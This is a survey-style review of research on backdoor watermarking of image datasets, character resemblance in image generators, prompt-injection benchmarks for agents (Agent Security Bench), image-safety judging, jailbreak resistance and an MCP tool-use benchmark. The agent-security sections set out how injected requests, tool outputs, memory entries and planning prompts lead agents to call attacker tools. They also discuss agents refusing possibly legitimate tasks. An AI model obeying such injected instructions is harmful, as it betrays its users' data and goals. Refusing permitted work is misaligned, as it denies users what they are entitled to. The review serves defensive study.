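DIAGNOSIS uses the data poisoning behind backdoor attacks to protect the owner of a collection of pictures. An artist, for example, may suspect that someone has fine-tuned a generator on their work. One could test whether a particular picture was in the training data, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DIAGNOSIS*, note that a leading test of this kind succeeded only 66.1 per cent of the time on Stable Diffusion v1-5, even with white-box access. Their method, published at ICLR 2024 with Wang as first of five authors, instead puts a shared mark on many pictures and looks for it in what the suspect model generates:

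1. Before publishing the pictures, the owner warps them so slightly that people barely notice.
2. The owner trains a classifier to tell warped pictures from unwarped ones.
3. When a suspect model appears, the owner has it generate 50 pictures and counts how many the classifier recognises as warped.
4. A statistical test decides whether the count is too high for a model that never saw the collection. If the classifier makes no mistakes on unmarked pictures, seven out of 50 is enough.

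The owner needs only pictures generated by the suspect model, not its weights. In one version, the owner warps every picture. In another, they warp only a fifth of the pictures and add the meaningless word "tq" to the start of those captions. This plants a backdoor, since the model then tends to produce warped pictures when a prompt begins with "tq". This version works only if whoever trains the model uses the owner's captions.

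The researchers tested nine combinations of generator, dataset and version. For each, they fine-tuned 20 models on marked pictures and 20 on unmarked ones, and DIAGNOSIS classified all 360 models correctly. On average, 91.2 per cent of the pictures generated by models trained on marked pictures appeared warped, compared with 5.1 per cent for the other models. The models in each set of 20 differed only in their random seeds, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than the same score on 360 unrelated models would be.

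Without a trigger word, 96 per cent of the output was warped when every picture in the collection was marked, 38 per cent when half were, and 12 per cent when a tenth were, which is too low to detect. With the trigger word "tq", marking 2 per cent of the pictures produced warped output 92 per cent of the time. This fits Clarke and colleagues' explanation of backdoors by contrast, because the unmarked pictures could help the model connect the warp with the word.

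DIAGNOSIS also worked when the person training the model knew about the marking but not which mark the owner had used. The researchers heavily compressed, blurred, sharpened or recoloured the pictures during training, or added noise, none of which reverses a warp. DIAGNOSIS made no mistakes on the 20 models tested with each treatment.

Regenerating the pictures with another model may be a more serious threat to the marks. SIREN, a follow-up from 2024, uses a neural network to add the mark (Li, Wei and colleagues, *Towards Reliable Verification of Unauthorized Data Usage in Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). Wang is the fourth of eight authors on the paper, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that SIREN traced every image when nobody interfered,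 but ordinary image-editing models could remove its marks with little loss of quality.

*RECOVER* (2026) points out that marking can't protect pictures already online, and describes a method that leaves pictures unaltered. *CDI Copyrighted Data Identification in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another approach, which combines weak evidence from many of the owner's pictures. With as few as 70 pictures, it can identify their use in training with more than 99 per cent confidence.

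Nearly all the DIAGNOSIS tests involved fine-tuning on collections of at most a few thousand pictures. The one test of ordinary training used a single dataset of bird pictures. The results therefore don't show whether an artist's few hundred marked pictures would leave a detectable trace in a generator trained on billions.

### Protected characters

A generator's output sometimes points to its training data without any marking. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how readily six image generators and one video generator produce six characters owned by entertainment companies: Spider-Man, Iron Man, the Hulk, Super Mario, Batman and Superman. Wang is the first of five authors on the study, *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, which appeared at ICML 2025.

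One set of prompts named the character. The other used descriptions written by GPT-4 that left out the name. Super Mario, for example, was described as a cheerful, plump plumber with a black moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Five people who knew the characters judged whether each result resembled the target.

Nearly every result did when the prompt named the character. The lowest rate was 83 per cent, for the Hulk in one version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The rates varied more when the prompt described the character instead. The last column averages the paper's figures for the six characters.

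| Generator, prompted with a description | Spider-Man | Super Mario | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 57.2% | 13.2% | 31.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 76.6% | 9.6% | 53.8% |
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT | 83.0% | 35.0% | 55.8% |
| DALL-E 3 through Microsoft Designer | 100.0% | 45.0% | 72.5% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 88.0% | 86.0% | 76.5% |
| Midjourney | 100.0% | 95.0% | 93.0% |

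The same model scored quite differently in ChatGPT and Microsoft Designer, so the rates depend on the product as well as the model. Comparisons with Stable Diffusion generators are also uneven because these accept only short prompts, so the researchers had to shorten the descriptions.

The paper calls these figures infringement rates, but they measure resemblance, not legal infringement. The prompts were designed to evoke a particular character, so the figures show how easily a user can get round a ban on names, not how often a lookalike appears by accident. The researchers think memorised training pictures are a likely cause of the resemblance, though they didn't examine the training data to check.

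Their remedy, TRIM, checks whether a generated picture appears to show a protected character. If it does, TRIM steers generation away from the character using guidance, a standard technique for pushing a picture towards or away from something as it forms. Wang and colleagues report that this is highly effective and only slightly reduces how well the pictures match their prompts. TRIM doesn't require retraining, but it has to intervene during generation. A company could therefore add it to its own service, but someone running an open model themselves could leave it out.

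## Security, safety rules and testing for language models and agents

An agent reads text from many places and cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places text where the agent will take it for an instruction. For example, an agent summarising a company's emails might open one that tells it to send out all the customer data, and obey. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this and related attacks work. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2025. Wang is the fifth of its eight authors, and Yongfeng Zhang is the last.

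### Four ways into an agent

Agent Security Bench covers four places where untrusted text can enter an agent:

- The user's request. Someone may tamper with it before it reaches the agent, for example through a dishonest prompt-writing service. This is direct prompt injection.
- A tool's output, such as the response from an outside service. This is indirect prompt injection.
- Stored memory. Agents often look up plans from earlier tasks, so a bad plan saved once can affect later work.
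- The planning instructions, hidden text that tells the agent its role and how to plan. Whoever writes them can plant a backdoor there without touching the model's weights.

The researchers built ten agents for ten scenarios, including finance, e-commerce and autonomous driving, and ran them on 13 language models. Of the benchmark's 420 tools, 20 do ordinary work and 400 belong to the attacker. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool. Every tool is simulated and returns a fixed message, which makes the tests repeatable.

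The benchmark includes 16 attacks and 11 defences. Its seven metrics include measures of successful attacks, refusals, ordinary tasks completed and errors in detecting attacks.

| Where the attack enters | Average success | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 72.68% | 25.20% (LLaMA3-8B) | 98.40% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| Tool's output | 27.55% | 4.80% (Mixtral-8x7B) | 62.45% (GPT-4o) |
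| Stored memory | 7.92% | 1.85% (LLaMA3-70B) | 25.65% (LLaMA3.1-8B) |
| Planning instructions | 42.12% | 4.75% (Mixtral-8x7B) | 100% (GPT-4o) |
| Request, tool output and memory together | 84.30% | 40.75% (LLaMA3-8B) | 100% (Gemma2-27B) |

The paper's headline figure is the combined attack's success rate of 84.30 per cent, while the average across the five rows is 46.91 per cent. Most of the combined attack's success comes from tampering with the user's request. Attacks on the request and memory together succeeded 83.02 per cent of the time, compared with 23.75 per cent for attacks on tool output and memory.

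More capable models weren't always safer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's, while weak models fail at the attacker's task as they do at any other. The best models partly offset this by refusing more often. GPT-4o refused 20.05 per cent of direct injections, compared with 3.00 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### What the defences achieved and cost

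Most of the defences against prompt injection reword the text that the agent reads or add to it. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against each defence, and how many ordinary tasks the agents completed with the defence on but no attack under way. The first row differs slightly from the averages above because these tests used only one version of each attack.

| Defence | Attack through request | Attack through tool output | Ordinary tasks completed |
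|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.38% | 27.98% | 29.46% |
| Markers around the user's request | 79.08% | 24.96% | 22.52% |
| Instruction to ignore other commands | 76.77% | 26.31% | 26.63% |
| Reminder of the task after tool output | not tested | 28.04% | 28.29% |
| Paraphrasing the request | 56.87% | not tested | 27.69% |
| Rewriting the request to fit security and the task | 44.45% | not tested | 26.38% |

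Only paraphrasing and rewriting made much difference, and neither helped GPT-4o. Attacks on it succeeded 55.50 per cent of the time with no defence, 62.50 per cent with paraphrasing and 60.20 per cent with rewriting. The researchers also had a language model look for poisoned entries in stored memory. It missed 66 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean ones.

Markers caused the largest drop in usefulness, lowering the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by 6.94 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call the loss slight, but the agents completed fewer than a third of these tasks to begin with, so markers reduced the number they completed by nearly a quarter.

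A low attack success rate can simply mean that an agent is incompetent. Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average rate, 19.01 per cent, but completed none of the ordinary tasks. The researchers therefore combine usefulness and security in one metric:

net resilient performance = share of ordinary tasks completed × (1 − attack success rate)

Mixtral scores 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every ordinary task, but 56.44 per cent of attacks on it succeeded, so it scores 43.56 per cent, the highest of the 13 models. The metric gives low scores to agents that are safe only because they can't do anything. But an agent that completes every task and resists only half the attacks gets the same score as one that completes half the tasks and resists every attack, and a bank would probably much prefer the second.

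### Who gave the instruction?

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that many definitions of prompt injection depend too much on what text says or where it appears. A request to delete a file may be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on who made it and why. If a user asks an agent to follow an online recipe, the agent should accept the instruction to bake at 350°F even though it comes from a stranger's website.

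Siu and colleagues therefore count an indirect prompt injection only if two things are true. The agent must follow an instruction from a source that nobody has authenticated, and the resulting action must not serve the user's task. More generally, they call an action secure if it meets four conditions:

- The agent's overall course of action serves a goal that the user may pursue.
- The individual action serves that goal too.
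- The instruction behind it comes from an authenticated source, or the action serves the user's task anyway.
- Information goes only where the permissions allow.

The objection is weak against Agent Security Bench's results for tool outputs, because the researchers wrote the injected instructions themselves and so know that the user didn't ask for the extra task. Calling the attacker's tool violates both parts of the stricter definition.

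The results for attacks that inject tasks into the user's request are more doubtful. The agent receives one message that appears to come entirely from its user, and some of the injected tasks look like normal work, such as correcting errors in a company's financial statements. An agent that carries out such a task may only be following what looks like a legitimate order. The 72.68 per cent success rate and the headline 84.30 per cent therefore both partly measure obedience to the apparent user.

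The same objection applies to the benchmark's refusal rate, which measures how often agents turn down tasks the researchers consider aggressive, such as permanently deleting a customer database. A system administrator might have a good reason to ask for that.

The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates don't describe current agents. But prompt injection was still unsolved in March 2026, when Siu and colleagues published their review of 87 papers. They concluded that filters look for suspicious patterns without identifying which text caused an action, so attackers can adapt to the filters, and the filters can flag harmless requests.

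Some defences work better than those in Agent Security Bench. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, another 2024 benchmark, where a detector cut successful attacks by 86 per cent. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent.

### Judging images against written rules

Whether an action is authorised depends on context, but some safety decisions seem to need only a written rule. During his internship at Meta, Wang led a project on whether a multimodal model could apply a platform's image rules without training on human-labelled examples. A platform could then change its rules without paying people to label pictures again. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, present a method called CLUE:

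1. A language model rates each rule for objectivity and rewrites it until it scores at least 9 out of 10. A ban on "suggestive" poses in swimwear, for instance, becomes a ban on legs spread beyond a stated angle.
2. A language model splits each rule into simple conditions that must all hold. For a rule about fatal injuries, these are that a person or animal is visible, that it has bloody injuries, and that the injuries seem likely to kill it.
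3. For each picture, a small, fast model discards the rules that clearly don't apply.
4. The multimodal model answers yes or no for each condition in the remaining rules.
5. If the answer is unclear, the model reasons in writing before it decides.

The fourth step has to correct for the model's expectations. One model gave "yes" a probability below 0.5 for many pictures that did show fatal injuries, apparently because it considered such content unlikely. CLUE therefore asks the same question without the picture. If s is the probability of "yes" with the picture and b is the probability without it, the paper's default settings work out as follows:

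- reject the condition if s < 0.7b
- accept it if s > 0.8 + 0.2b

For borderline cases, CLUE may also remove the main object from the picture. It treats the condition as met if the probability of "yes" then falls by more than 0.6. This guards against misleading background details, such as blood on the ground near an uninjured animal.

CLUE classified 94.8 per cent of pictures correctly with InternVL2-76B, the largest model tested. The same model's accuracy was 85.5 per cent when it was given all the rules in one question, and 82.2 per cent when it also reasoned step by step. On three smaller models, CLUE raised accuracy from 66–68 per cent to 86–87 per cent. Rewording the rule about poses increased accuracy on that rule from 74 to 98 per cent.

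The researchers tested CLUE on about 700 pictures that broke a rule and 700 that nearly did. An image generator made all of them from prompts based on the same 14 rewritten rules. The test therefore measures how well CLUE applies those rules, not whether they ban the right things. For example, one rule forbids any picture of a person taking a shower or bath, which would rule out many soap advertisements.

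### Rules or cases

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (ACL 2026), Jin, Wu and colleagues studied what happens when a fixed rule doesn't fit the situation. Wang is seventh of the paper's 13 authors. In their example, a teacher wants students to attack a simple website set up for a security class, and a rule against helping with cyberattacks would block this harmless request.

The paper builds on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. Jin and colleagues compared a long, detailed set of rules with a short statement of principle with example cases. They put each in the prompt, and also trained models on reasoning produced with each. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded with PAIR, a method of jailbreaking (getting round a model's safety training).

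| Model | Where the guidance went | No guidance | Long rules | Short principle and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | prompt | 44.41% | 78.27% | 72.15% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | prompt | 33.55% | 58.51% | 55.23% |
| Deepthought-8B | prompt | 83.97% | 55.77% | 48.42% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | training | 44.41% | 38.02% | 30.48% |
| Deepthought-8B | training | 83.97% | 79.92% | 78.64% |

Cases did better than long rules in every row and against a second jailbreak method. But putting either kind of guidance in the prompt made the two LLaMA models easier to jailbreak with PAIR than giving them no guidance. Long rules in the prompt also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. Training on cases reduced helpfulness too, but by less than training on long rules.

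The version with cases also has much shorter rules, so the comparison changes two things at once. Testing the short principle without cases would show how much the cases contribute.

The researchers then developed CADA, which trains a model with reinforcement learning on 500 harmful requests. The model loses a point for complying, gets nothing for refusing without an explanation and gains a point for refusing after reasoning about the request. A penalty for moving too far from the original model helps keep the trained model from refusing harmless requests.

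CADA reduced the success rate of the PAIR jailbreak attack to 20.4 per cent on LLaMA-3-8B but only to 76.2 per cent on Deepthought-8B. The models also answered slightly more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, rising from 88.0 to 89.1 per cent for LLaMA and from 88.8 to 91.2 per cent for Deepthought. Jin and colleagues compared CADA only with other ways of training on cases, so these results don't show that it would beat reinforcement learning with long rules.

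According to both papers, a model does worse when it has to handle a long rule set all at once. CLUE makes the rules more precise and avoids this problem by asking about one condition at a time. Jin and colleagues prefer examples to detailed rules, and didn't try asking about conditions separately.

The tasks also differ. In the image test, the rule defines the right answer, so a more precise rule is easier to apply correctly. Jin and colleagues judged models by whether they helped with harmful requests and answered harmless ones, and a model following a precise rule can still fail at either. The papers do disagree on whether precise rules can capture what people want from a safety system, but the image test can't settle this because its labels come from the rules.

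In *ProSec*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) gave code-writing models tasks likely to produce known security flaws, had them fix the flawed code and trained them to prefer the fixed versions. The resulting models were 25.2 to 35.4 per cent more secure than models trained on an earlier dataset, with no loss of general coding ability. The paper appeared at ICML 2025, with Wang as fifth of six authors.

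### MCP-Bench

MCP-Bench, Wang's first-author benchmark from Accenture, appeared at ICLR in 2026. It connects agents to 28 live MCP servers, services that each offer tools for a particular purpose, with 250 tools in total. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models on 104 tasks. One task, planning a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver, requires tools for maps, weather and national parks.

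OpenAI's o4-mini model looked for tools whose output could serve as another tool's input and wrote the tasks around these chains. An automatic filter discarded tasks that scored below 9 out of 10 for solvability or below 5 out of 10 for usefulness. The model then rewrote the remaining tasks as conversational requests that don't name the tools or list the steps, and people checked the results. During the test, each agent also had access to ten irrelevant servers with more than 100 tools in total.

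From the published figures, the overall score appears to be the average of four parts. Software checks whether tool calls are valid and run without errors. A language model, again o4-mini by default, grades task completion, tool use and planning. It grades each task five times, with the criteria in a different order each time, because the order can affect the grades. The table shows five of the 20 models, with scores from August 2025.

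| Model | Valid tool calls | Task completion | Tool use | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.995 | 0.753 | 0.758 | 0.494 | 0.749 |
| o3 | 0.988 | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.476 | 0.715 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.995 | 0.615 | 0.680 | 0.435 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4o | 0.967 | 0.468 | 0.607 | 0.339 | 0.595 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.921 | 0.278 | 0.331 | 0.181 | 0.428 |

GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the 20 models. Nearly every model made valid tool calls, so the points for these calls add almost the same amount to every total and make the gaps between models look smaller. Those points account for more than half of LLaMA 3.1 8B's overall score. Planning was the weakest area for all five models, particularly running independent steps in parallel. These models are now old, so the ranking is of little use for judging current agents.

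The judge that grades the agents is given o4-mini's analysis of how the tools fit together, so it may mark down an agent that finds a different but equally good route. The judge also works from a summary of what the agent did and has no independent answer key, so an agent that faithfully repeated wrong information from a tool could still get a good mark.

Three people reviewed the judge's scores and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 2. The average was 1.43, between partial and full agreement. They saw the scores before giving their opinions, which may have made them more likely to agree. The researchers also compared scores from three judges, but all three were OpenAI models, so the comparison couldn't reveal a shared preference for OpenAI's models, which took the top three places in the ranking.

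Live servers make the tasks realistic, but they can change or go offline. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) identifies this as a problem for reproducing results and uses 141 locally maintained servers instead. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) keeps live servers but scores agents by the effects of their actions.

MCP-Bench measures how well agents complete tasks. It doesn't test whether they resist hostile instructions, and the ten extra servers are only distractions. An agent could get a high score and still obey an instruction hidden in a web page. In Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o completed more ordinary tasks than any other model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was also the most likely to follow an attacker's instructions in a tool's output.
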